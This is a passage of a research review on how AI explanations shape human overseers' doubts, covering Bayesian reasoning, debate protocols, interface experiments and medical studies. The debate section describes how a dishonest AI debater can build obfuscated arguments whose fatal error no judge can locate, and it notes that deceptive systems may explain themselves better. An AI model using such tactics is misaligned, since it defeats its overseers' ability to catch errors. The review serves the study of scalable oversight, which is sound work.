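Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone, but their main test doesn't support this. People who had seen wrong explanations did about as well afterwards as people who had seen only the answers. They did nine points worse than people who had seen right explanations, but chance could plausibly produce that difference (p = 0.085). The evidence that wrong explanations harmed people's understanding is somewhat better. When participants described the three styles in their own words, those who had seen wrong explanations scored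 lower than those who had seen only answers (p = 0.046).

The AI's answers in this experiment were always right, so nobody could have dropped a correct doubt about them. The result still matters for oversight because an overseer needs her own knowledge to recognise a bad explanation. If some of that knowledge came from the AI's earlier explanations, she may find a new one convincing because it repeats a mistake they contained.

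### Telling the causes apart

Several of these causes can operate at once, and each can sometimes lead people to accept a plausible explanation of a wrong answer. What keeps a person doubting should differ from one cause to another.

| Suspected cause | What should preserve more doubts | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing that the answer is right | Asking people to explain how it could be wrong | Asking them to reread the explanation |
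| Overrated understanding | Asking people to write out each step from memory | Asking only whether they understand |
| Any reason will do | Giving no reason | Replacing an empty reason with a relevant one |
| Length | Cutting words that add no evidence | Improving the reasons at the same length |
| A feeling of clarity | Making the same explanation harder to follow | Making a check free |
| Belief by default | Asking whether the output is wrong, not whether the AI is lying | Making the explanation shorter |
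| Cost of checking | Making a check cheaper or an error more expensive | Rewording an explanation that nobody can check |
| Training on approval | Using a model trained on correctness | Paying readers more to judge the same text |

Some of the predictions conflict. If a reviewer writes out why the caching story would make the repair sound, Koehler's account implies that she should become more confident in it, while Rozenblit and Keil's results suggest that she should discover gaps in her understanding and become less confident. The outcome may depend on what she is asked to write, since arguing that a conclusion is true differs from describing how a mechanism works. An experiment could test this by giving both tasks to people who had read the same explanation.

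If people accept weak evidence mainly because checking takes effort, they should accept more errors when an explanation is harder to read, or at least no fewer, whereas if they accept it mainly because it is clear, they should accept fewer. The maze studies support the effort account, because people accepted more wrong suggestions with written directions than with a highlighted route. But the highlighted route also made errors visible, so the comparison isn't a clean test. A better test would use explanations that are equally uninformative and differ only in how easy they are to follow.

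A more direct test would measure belief and willingness to check separately. Participants would first say how likely an output was to be wrong, and why. They would then read an explanation, give a new estimate, and choose whether to buy a decisive check. The price of the check would vary from case to case. A reviewer who still put the chance of error at 53% but declined an expensive check would be responding to the price, and should accept the check when it was free. A reviewer whose estimate had fallen to 5% would have taken the explanation as an answer, and might decline even a free check. Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence but offered no check. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how much effort checking took and measured how much money explanations were worth to people, but their main measure was whether people accepted the AI's wrong answers, not how likely they thought each answer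 was to be wrong.

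## Is it reasonable to keep doubting an explanation one cannot fault?

Doubting an explanation one cannot fault is often reasonable, because most readers would miss many of the flaws it might contain. But this doesn't justify dismissing everything that might reassure the doubter.

The reviewer has examined the agent's explanation of the forty-second test run and found no flaw in it. The argument for giving up her doubt is that a rational person follows the evidence, so she should accept the repair. Many people treat something like this as a duty. Fantl's *The Limitations of the Open Mind* describes the ideal that someone who hears an argument against her view should either show where it goes wrong or become less confident. This ideal has merit, since a person who could ignore any argument she disliked would never learn from one.

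The problem is that she examined the explanation and not the repair. Suppose that in a third of the cases where the code is wrong, the caching explanation is entirely true and the mistake is elsewhere. Even a perfect reader would find no flaw in the explanation in those cases. If she started from a 57% chance that the code was wrong, finding no flaw would lower it only to 31%.

### What it is worth to find no flaw

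Now suppose, more generously, that the explanation contains a flaw whenever the output is wrong. Finding no flaw is then evidence that the output is right, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the reviewer detects flaws. If she detects 30% of flawed explanations and never faults a sound one, she finds nothing in 70% of the wrong cases and all of the right ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance of error falls from 57% to 48%. The table shows the results for other detection rates, and for a reviewer who also wrongly faults 20% of sound explanations.

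| Flawed explanations she detects | Chance of error if she never faults a sound one | Chance of error if she faults 20% of sound ones |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48% | 54% |
| 70% | 29% | 33% |
| 95% | 6% | 8% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% |

She would have to detect at least 96% of flaws to get down to the 5% at which she would approve. Readers tested by Park and colleagues noticed only 39% of missing steps, even though they had just been asked to look for errors.

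She can't tell which row she is in from her impression of the argument, because a flaw she has missed feels the same as no flaw. She needs a record of how often she catches errors, which a colleague could create by planting errors in some explanations and counting how many she finds. Twenty planted errors would be too few, since a reader who found 19 of them might still have a true detection rate of only 75%. She would have to find about 75 in a row before she could be 95% confident of a rate of at least 96%. The planted errors would also have to resemble the ones the agent makes. Rereading an explanation helps less than it seems to, because people tend to miss the same thing twice.

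Fantl makes the same point with arguments that almost everyone rejects, such as trick proofs that 1 = 0. In a common version, *a* and *b* are equal numbers other than zero, so *a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*². Dividing both sides by their common factor, *a* − *b*, leaves *a* + *b* = *b*, so 2 = 1 and therefore 1 = 0. The mistake is dividing by *a* − *b*, which is zero. A child who can't find the mistake should still reject the conclusion, because it's not surprising that a trick proof could fool her.

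A rational person follows the evidence, and the reviewer's evidence includes the short run and her own record as a reader. One might object that a sound explanation supports its conclusion however poor her record is. Fantl answers with a case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a man solves a logic puzzle and then learns that he has taken a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong nearly every time. The drug hasn't affected him, and the facts of the puzzle still prove his answer, but he should become much less confident because he can't tell whether he is in the unaffected 20%. The philosopher Roger White worries that this verdict gives too little credit to someone who has reasoned correctly. Fantl replies that a reader without the training to evaluate an argument isn't reasoning competently about it, even if her conclusion is right.

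Fantl uses these points to defend people who dismiss clever arguments for conclusions they know are false. The reviewer is in a weaker position because she doesn't know that the repair failed. She may give the explanation little weight, but she has no grounds for refusing to hear it. She should also be suspicious of any flaw she finds. People look harder for mistakes in arguments they dislike, and Fantl notes that they sometimes find mistakes that aren't there. If she detects 30% of flawed explanations and wrongly faults 20% of sound ones, finding a flaw raises the chance of error only to 67%.

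### Epistemic learned helplessness

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a friend in business who complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments. Alexander thinks this lack often protects people. He used to read books of pseudohistory and find them convincing, then find the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped being swayed this way only when he read several such writers who each made an excellent case for a theory that contradicted the others. If five theories are mutually exclusive, at least four of them must be false, even if the case for each is excellent.

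Alexander concluded that if false arguments would convince him as easily as true ones, he should ignore the feeling of conviction and keep his earlier opinion. A convincing argument then has a likelihood ratio of 1. He called this response "epistemic learned helplessness", after experiments in which animals stopped trying to escape from shocks once they learned that nothing they did made a difference.

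Doubting every explanation one cannot fault would be a disastrous general policy, because nobody could ever correct a person who followed it. Alexander does this only with skilful arguments in fields he knows little about, and otherwise trusts his own reasoning. How sensible it is to keep an earlier opinion also depends on how sensible that opinion was. The reviewer should keep the 57% she reached after seeing the short run, not the 10% she started with.

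### Errors that nobody can locate

A reader might hope that an expert, or another AI, could find the flaw for her. Researchers have explored this through AI debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer before a human judge. One system breaks its case into smaller claims, and its opponent picks one to dispute. They repeat this until they disagree about something simple enough for the judge to check. If debate worked, the judge could trust a very long argument after seeing a small part of it.

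Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested the idea with people as debaters and judges, partly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error but no clue to where it was. In what they call an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that a few false steps led to a wrong conclusion, but neither knows which steps are false.

They illustrate this with a very large number that is the product of two primes. An honest debater can run a quick test that proves the number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors below some value X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false. But if she could always tell which one, she could keep narrowing the range until she found the factors, which is far harder than proving that they exist. She therefore has conclusive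 grounds for doubt, even though she can't say where the argument goes wrong.

A dishonest debater can also claim that a sound argument must contain an error somewhere. The judge sees much the same thing in both cases, a long argument in which every step she checks turns out to be correct. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and may contain one false step that would ruin it. If she checks 50 steps at random, she has a 5% chance of finding the false step if it exists, so finding nothing lowers a 57% chance of error to 56%. She would have to check about 960 steps to lower it to 5%.

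The honest debater could still win by convincing the judge that her opponent would have found any error in her argument. Barnes and Christiano think this might work for the prime-number example, where the proof behind the quick test is much easier to check than the claims about factors. They saw no such difference in their physics debates. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes, and that the arguments for many important decisions are neither.

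### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

Doubly-efficient debate, a later proposal, requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument in that form can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a method that doesn't require finding the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and they continue from that claim until they reach one a person can judge. If one of ten claims is false and neither AI can tell which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true.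 The prover can't reliably show that any of these estimates is far off, so it gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

The proof makes two main assumptions. Honest provers must know the answers to the smaller claims they make, and their arguments must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of those claims never greatly change the probability of the main one. The protocol rejects a true answer if the prover can defend it only with an unstable argument. The guarantee also covers only average results over many questions, so individual verdicts can still be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected an error in their main theorem caused by their definition of stability.

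*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for each question and shows more simply why stability matters. Suppose an AI says that two-thirds of the published studies support a claim, when a simple majority would be enough. If there is no majority, the AI must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of those it counted as support. Each supporting study that a checker picks at random has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing the error. If she started from a 57% chance of error, checking 12 studies and finding that they all held up would reduce it to about 4%. But if the AI says that 50 of 99 studies support the claim, a single mistake could overturn the majority, and she would have to check all 50.

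In their protocol, an AI that relies on such a delicate argument loses the debate. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if its only access to human judgement is through asking questions and receiving answers. A better method would therefore need to use something about how people reach those judgements.

It is unclear how much this helps in practice. Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) summarizes the first protocol. In a comment on that summary, Barnes praised the mathematics but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. For example, a proof in which every step must be correct isn't stable. Irving said that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem.

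*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train language models with the prover-estimator protocol, which the models failed to learn. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed its behaviour. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way such models learn. However, their models had between one and eight billion parameters and often couldn't divide a claim into relevant parts, so the failure is weak evidence about how stronger models would do. The experiment also didn't test obfuscated arguments.

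The distinction is still useful to someone reading an explanation outside a formal debate. If a conclusion rests on many separate pieces of evidence and would still hold if several of them failed, a few random checks can settle a doubt about it. The caching story is different, because one mistake about which code the tool treated as unchanged would make it worthless. For mathematical claims, where every step matters, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply proofs that a machine can check.

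### The dogmatism paradox

A doubter who may distrust arguments she can't fault might go on to distrust everything that contradicts her. A philosophical paradox seems to permit this. Saul Kripke presented it in a 1972 lecture, and Gilbert Harman published a version in 1973. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* recounts, it starts from the fact that nobody can know something false. If a woman knows that a claim is true, she also knows that any evidence against it is misleading. She should disregard evidence she knows is misleading. It seems to follow that once she knows something, she may disregard all future evidence against it.

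Roy Sorensen's version (1988) shows how odd this is. A woman knows that her car is in the car park. She infers that if her reliable colleague Doug says he saw a tow truck take a car just like hers, his report will be misleading. When Doug does say this, she dismisses his report. She could use the same reasoning to dismiss a call from the towing company, and even the sight of her empty parking space.

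Harman replies that new evidence can destroy knowledge. The car's owner knew where it was until she heard Doug's report, but she no longer knows, so she can't infer that the report is misleading. Sorensen adds that some conditional statements are useless for drawing conclusions, because a person should stop believing them as soon as their first half comes true.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that she is 99% sure her car is there. Doug would report it gone half the time if it were gone, and once in a thousand times if it were there. Beforehand, she can be 99.5% sure that she won't hear a true report from him that it is gone, but mainly because he probably won't report it gone at all. Once he does, the chance that he is mistaken is only 17%.

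Other philosophers deny that there is a real paradox. Biro (2022), in *"Dogmatism" and Dogmatism*, argues that people can be guided only by what they think they know, and they may be wrong about that. Baumann (2013), in *Knowledge And Dogmatism*, argues that knowledge never entitles anyone to ignore evidence. Harman's reply doesn't explain why a person who still has her knowledge shouldn't protect it by avoiding contrary evidence. Fantl accepts part of the dogmatist's conclusion, because a person may still know something well supported after encountering weak evidence against it.

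In any case, the paradox doesn't support the reviewer, because it concerns people who know something, and she can only put the chance that the repair is faulty at 57%. Treating that as knowledge and then dismissing every reassurance would be dogmatic on any of these views.

It would be worse to treat each reassurance as further proof of guilt, as a suspicious person does when he says that only a liar would have such a good answer. Bayes' rule allows a good answer to raise suspicion only if a bad one would lower it. Suppose the reviewer expects a satisfying reply about 80% of the time, and getting one would raise her estimate that the system is faulty from 57% to 60%. Her possible estimates, weighted by their probability, must average 57%, so an unsatisfying reply would have to lower her estimate to about 45%. If she would become more suspicious after either reply, she has made up her mind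 before asking. Becoming more suspicious after a good answer can make sense if faulty systems really do give better explanations than sound ones, as deliberately deceptive systems may.

However, she may give a reassurance no weight if she would have received it whether or not the repair worked. The reassurance should then neither raise nor lower her estimate.

### When a doubt may persist

A person may reasonably keep doubting an explanation if they can say what evidence would end the doubt and they don't yet have that evidence. The reviewer meets this condition, because a clean rerun of the full tests would end her doubt. Until then, she doesn't have to refute the caching explanation or even think it unlikely.

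The evidence she names must be something that sound work would probably produce. If she demanded proof that the shop's software contained no mistakes, good and bad repairs would both fail. She should also name the evidence in advance, ideally in writing, because it is easy to think of one more test after the first has passed. If the rerun passes and she still wants another test, she needs a reason. A high initial error rate could be one, but she could have allowed for that beforehand by asking for two tests.

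Being able to name a test doesn't justify a baseless doubt, since anyone can invent a test for any suspicion. The reviewer should also let a doubt go, without waiting for one particular result, if several independent pieces of weaker evidence together bring the chance of error down to 5%.

Sometimes the reviewer must decide before she can get decisive evidence. If nobody can reproduce the double charge outside the real shop, she could release the repair to a small group of customers and refund any duplicate payments. If the original fault affected 2% of orders, 200 orders would very probably expose a failed repair. Since the release is a test, she shouldn't record it as a sign that the doubt is over.

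In other cases the evidence will never exist. A university that offers extra help to a student because an AI predicts that he will drop out can't find out what he would have done without it. His adviser may have good reason to doubt the prediction, perhaps because she knows his bad term followed an illness. She can still ask how often the AI was right about similar students who received no help. If it was right about 70% of them, a persuasive explanation doesn't justify putting his risk higher or disregarding his illness, even if she can't refute the explanation. She then has to decide under uncertainty by weighing the harm each mistake would do. Unneeded help does little harm, so she might offer it while still doubting the prediction. If the university wanted to expel him on the same evidence, her doubt would be a strong reason to refuse.

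## Which ways of presenting AI advice protect correct doubts?

Links to sources that people can check are the best-supported way to protect correct doubts. In an experiment with 308 people, participants accepted a smaller share of wrong answers when they were given links, and they did not reject more right ones. Asking people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's is a more common recommendation, but there is little evidence that it protects correct judgements more than mistaken ones.

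Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones both matter, because a general warning above every answer can reduce accepted errors just by making people reject more answers, right or wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo et al., 2025) found something similar. Its 400 participants answered questions alone, then answered again after seeing a language model's advice in a modified form, for example with a disclaimer. According to a summary by Palod and colleagues, the modifications reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

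### Recording a judgement first

Cognitive forcing designs make people think about a case before they can rely on the AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think*. One made people decide before seeing the advice, another made them ask for it, and the third made them wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

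A year later, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found in *Who Goes First?* that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording a reading first didn't lengthen the task, but it seems to have made some radiologists treat a disagreement as settled rather than as a reason to look again.

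The dermatology study by Xu and colleagues compared showing the AI's answer before and after people made their own judgment. Some participants judged each photograph alone, then saw the AI's answer and judged again. Others saw the AI's answer from the start, then reconsidered with it hidden. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that people relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before forming their own view.

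The figures behind that statement are less firm. They measure the share of "deferential" participants, those who were right only when the AI was. Among people without medical training, this share was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, in the groups given written explanations. The study divided 153 physicians into eight groups of about 19, so that increase is roughly four people.

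Whether participants judged before or after seeing the AI's advice made no detectable difference to final accuracy. For the lay participants, the confidence interval rules out a difference of more than about three points in either direction. Xu and colleagues nevertheless write that seeing the AI first led to worse results when the AI was wrong. Both findings can be true because the AI was right on ten of the twelve photographs, so a loss of one point on those would cancel a gain of five points on the other two. Judging first may have preserved some correct judgements but prevented some useful corrections.

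To find out whether commitment protects sound doubts or just makes people stubborn, a researcher has to count switches from right to wrong and from wrong to right. In the invented figures used earlier to explain the right-to-wrong switch rate, people gave up 36 correct judgements and corrected 90 mistakes. If commitment reduced both kinds of switching by a third, people would keep 12 more correct judgements but correct 30 fewer mistakes, and their accuracy would fall from 75.4% to 73.6%. The right-to-wrong switch rate would also fall, from 30% to 20%, so a researcher who measured only that rate would conclude that commitment had helped.

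Some evidence suggests that people hold on to their first answers too stubbornly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles before seeing an AI's answer. Each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting an AI answer that contradicted their own. But their confidence averaged 3.66 when only 37% of their first answers were right, so it must have protected many mistakes.

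Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues write in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* that suggestions from diagnostic software improved physicians' accuracy if they arrived before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped if they arrived afterwards. Physicians who form a hypothesis first may be safer from bad advice, but they also benefit less from good advice.

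Recording a first judgement is still useful because it lets an organisation track how often its overseers give up correct judgements.

### Links to sources

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. They often looked for sources, and they became suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself. The researchers then tested the effects of sources and self-contradictory explanations in an experiment with 308 adults in the United States.

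Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered each one too, and half of its answers were wrong. Theta's answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. Participants could also write a follow-up question for Theta or say that they were satisfied.

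| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Follow-up question when right | Follow-up question when wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 71.4% | 65.3% | 58 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 28.2% | 27.6% | 64 seconds |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 34.4% | 47.1% | 79 seconds |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 12.7% | 25.6% | 82 seconds |

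The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, which explains why people in the first row accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The acceptance rates won't carry over to easier questions, but the differences between rows are informative. Sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by ten points and raised acceptance of right answers by six. The change depended on whether the answer was right (p = 0.002), so sources did more than make people generally suspicious.

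In this experiment, the closest measure of whether people still had doubts was whether they wanted to ask a follow-up question. About two-thirds did when they saw only the answer. Adding an explanation reduced that to 28%, whether the answer was right or wrong. With sources, people had a further question about 47% of wrong answers and 34% of right ones, so sources left more doubts open when the answer was wrong.

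Adding an explanation to the sources undid much of their benefit. It raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7, compared with sources alone. If people behaved the same way, showing both would still produce more correct final answers when the AI was right in more than about 57% of cases. A company that wants high overall accuracy might reasonably show both, but one that mainly wants its staff to catch errors would do better with sources alone, at least on questions like these.

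Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and people opened at least one in only 26% of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Careful people may be both more likely to open sources and more likely to be right, so the whole difference can't be attributed to opening sources. People who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the sources were real and generally accurate.

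Links can also reassure people who don't open them. Some participants wrote that an answer seemed more credible with sources, so Kim and colleagues warn that irrelevant or invented sources might do harm.

### Contradictions in an explanation

Three of the twelve explanations for Theta's wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil began with the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent.

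This comparison is weaker than the one for sources, because the contradictions were accidental and occurred in three particular questions. None of the right answers came with a contradictory explanation, so nobody knows how many right answers people would have rejected for that reason. Seven in ten people still accepted a conclusion that the figures in the same paragraph refuted.

Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions. That would probably help with careless errors, but it could not help with the other nine explanations or with the caching story, which contains no contradiction.

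### Evidence on the same screen

People check evidence far more often when it is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants could click to open two documents that the AI had used, in the same window. 64% of them opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people caught more errors when checking was easy.

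One group saw the AI's verdict and its stated certainty. A second group also read an explanation of the verdict, with references to the documents, and a third read an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain. Participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

| Shown with the evidence | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 1.0 |
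| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 1.0 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.0 |

The differences between the groups were no larger than chance would produce, and all three were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, as measured by d'. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can see the evidence. That is a fair reading, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much difference the evidence made.

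The task also encouraged caution. There was no penalty for choosing "Do more research", and it is less of a commitment than declaring the AI wrong. In early trials, where people judged the claims themselves, they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit to direct attention back to the AI. An overseer who must decide whether a claim is true might do well to read the documents and ignore the AI, as those early participants often did.

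Explanations reduced checking. Without them, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that received explanations. Participants who saw explanations made no worse decisions, perhaps because the explanations quoted the relevant passages. Warren and colleagues point out that a system could exploit this by quoting selectively. Participants also had no information about who wrote the documents, and some treated statistics as a sign of quality, so they might easily have trusted a misleading document full of numbers.

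### Probabilities and automatic referral

An interface can also show how likely the AI's answer is to be right, or pass uncertain cases to a person. Cohen and colleagues tested showing these probabilities on two kinds of problem, with 20 people in each group and an AI that was right on six out of ten problems. They counted an error as corrected only if the person rejected the AI's answer and found the right one.

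On visual puzzles, people who read a written explanation followed 84.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 16.2% of its wrong ones. People who saw probabilities followed 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. The difference in corrections could be due to chance (p = 0.055), and different models had produced the answers for the two groups, so some errors may have been easier to spot. In an earlier abstract, Cohen, Feng and Bloch called the pattern a "Persuasion Paradox" and described the advantage of probabilities as significant, but the revised paper doesn't support calling it significant.

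On logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, the results were very different.

| Shown on logic questions | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

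Showing people probabilities had the same effect as a general warning would. They corrected more errors but also followed fewer right answers, and their accuracy fell slightly. With the AI's explanations, people corrected more errors and followed more right answers, and their accuracy rose well above the AI's own 60%, probably because they could check each step of the argument against the question. However, the groups were small, and people still failed to correct more than half of the errors. The paper also gives identical test statistics for corrections and accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

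For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the final answers would have been if the system had used the AI's answer whenever the AI gave its first choice a much higher probability than its second, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people who had seen the probabilities. Nobody worked under this rule, which was applied afterwards to answers already collected.

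The rule would have raised accuracy by stopping people from rejecting the AI's correct answers. It would have kept 95.0% of those answers but corrected only 31.2% of the AI's errors, fewer than people had corrected on their own. This kind of referral can save work and raise average accuracy, but when the AI is confidently wrong, it discards the person's justified doubt along with any correct answer they gave.

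### Arguments on both sides

In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, arguments for and against an answer helped people judge it. These arguments seemed to help most when people doubted that they could solve the problem, while reasoning traces and summaries seemed to help more when people were familiar with it. These comparisons split groups of only 25 people, so they are suggestive at most.

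Debate also lets each side answer the other. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) had people judge questions about stories they couldn't read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time when two experts argued for opposing answers, and 74% of the time when a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reported a similar advantage over a single adviser when AI debaters argued about disputed factual claims on topics such as Covid-19.

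The debaters in the story experiment could show judges genuine passages from the text. Part of debate's advantage may therefore come from evidence that an opponent had reason to find and a lone advocate had reason to leave out. A debate about the caching explanation would do little to help the reviewer if neither side could show her the test records.

A model can also be used only as a critic. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to find faults in code. It found many real bugs but also invented some, which can lead a reviewer to reject sound work. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. This arrangement is useful because the model raises doubts and the person discards the baseless ones.

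### The form of a medical explanation

The radiology study by Spitzer and colleagues, published in npj Digital Medicine in 2026, shows that offering alternative diagnoses can backfire. In the study, 101 American radiologists each received twenty cases with a short history and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

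| Shown to radiologists | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The table gives ranges because results varied with whether the explanation was correct. When the AI gave a list of diagnoses, radiologists counted as "following" it if they chose the first one.

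Radiologists who saw the list followed wrong diagnoses more than twice as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. In one case, a woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years and more masses in her liver. She had a melanoma of the eye that had spread. GPT-4 listed metastatic carcinoma first, explained why the other four possibilities were less likely, and left out melanoma of the eye. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete, so doctors choose among the items and stop looking for others. The first diagnosis on the list was also wrong more often than the single diagnosis, and some of those extra errors may have been especially tempting.

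Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results overall. Diagnostic accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI and 7.2 points higher than with a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists spotting errors in the AI's reasoning more easily. The table gives little support for that explanation. With the reasoning, radiologists followed more of the correct diagnoses, but they still followed about 30% of the wrong ones, compared with 25% to 31% without it.

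The AI was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%). When the researchers kept only the cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. They caution that this excludes the cases where the AI's help mattered most, and another analysis that adjusted for correctness did favour the reasoning. On present evidence, step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists accept good advice but makes them neither more nor less likely to keep their correct doubts.

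### The interventions compared

Three of the changes in the table below improved both numbers: adding sources, adding arguments on both sides, and explaining answers to logic questions. The results for the last two come from groups of 20 to 25 people. Arrows show the change from the simpler presentation, and a dash marks a missing time figure. For the logic questions, the first column of figures counts errors that people failed to correct.

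| Change | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Extra time | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer (Xu and colleagues) | Possibly fewer | Unclear; overall accuracy unchanged | — | 623 lay people, 153 physicians |
| Disclaimers and similar changes (Bo and colleagues) | Fewer | Unclear; no better reliance overall | — | 400 people |
| Adding sources (Kim and colleagues) | 78% → 68% | 33% → 27% | 21 seconds | 308 US adults |
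| Adding an explanation (Kim and colleagues) | 78% → 83% | 33% → 22% | 6 seconds | The same 308 |
| Contradictory instead of consistent explanation (Kim and colleagues) | 83% → 70% | Not tested | No clear change | The same 308 |
| Explaining the verdict beside the evidence (Warren and colleagues) | 36% → 39% | 27% → 24% | — | 208 online participants |
| Explaining uncertainty beside the evidence (Warren and colleagues) | 36% → 32% | 27% → 29% | — | The same 208 |
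| Adding probabilities, logic questions (Cohen and colleagues) | 73% → 65% | 38% → 45% | — | 40 people |
| Adding an AI explanation, logic questions (Cohen and colleagues) | 73% → 53% | 38% → 11% | — | 40 people |
| Adding arguments on both sides (Palod and colleagues) | 54% → 47% | 40% → 32% | — | 50 high-school graduates |
| Five ranked diagnoses instead of one (Spitzer and colleagues) | 25–31% → 63–80% | 10–19% → 12–25% | — | 101 radiologists in four groups |
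| Adding step-by-step reasoning (Spitzer and colleagues) | 25–31% → 30% | 10–19% → 6–9% | — | The same 101 |

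## How can a review procedure keep a doubt open until it is resolved?

A review procedure can keep a doubt open by making approval depend on a particular piece of evidence, which the overseer names in advance and gets from a source other than the AI. No published trial appears to have tested such a procedure with AI outputs. The case for it comes from financial regulation, auditing and safety engineering, where people have long had to handle plausible answers from interested parties.

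### Bernard Madoff's answers

For years, the New York fund manager Bernard Madoff reported steady profits from trades he had not made and used new clients' money to pay earlier ones. Between 1992 and his confession in December 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US financial regulator, received six substantial complaints about him. It conducted three examinations and two investigations without discovering the fraud. The SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, investigated the failure and summarised the findings for the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009).

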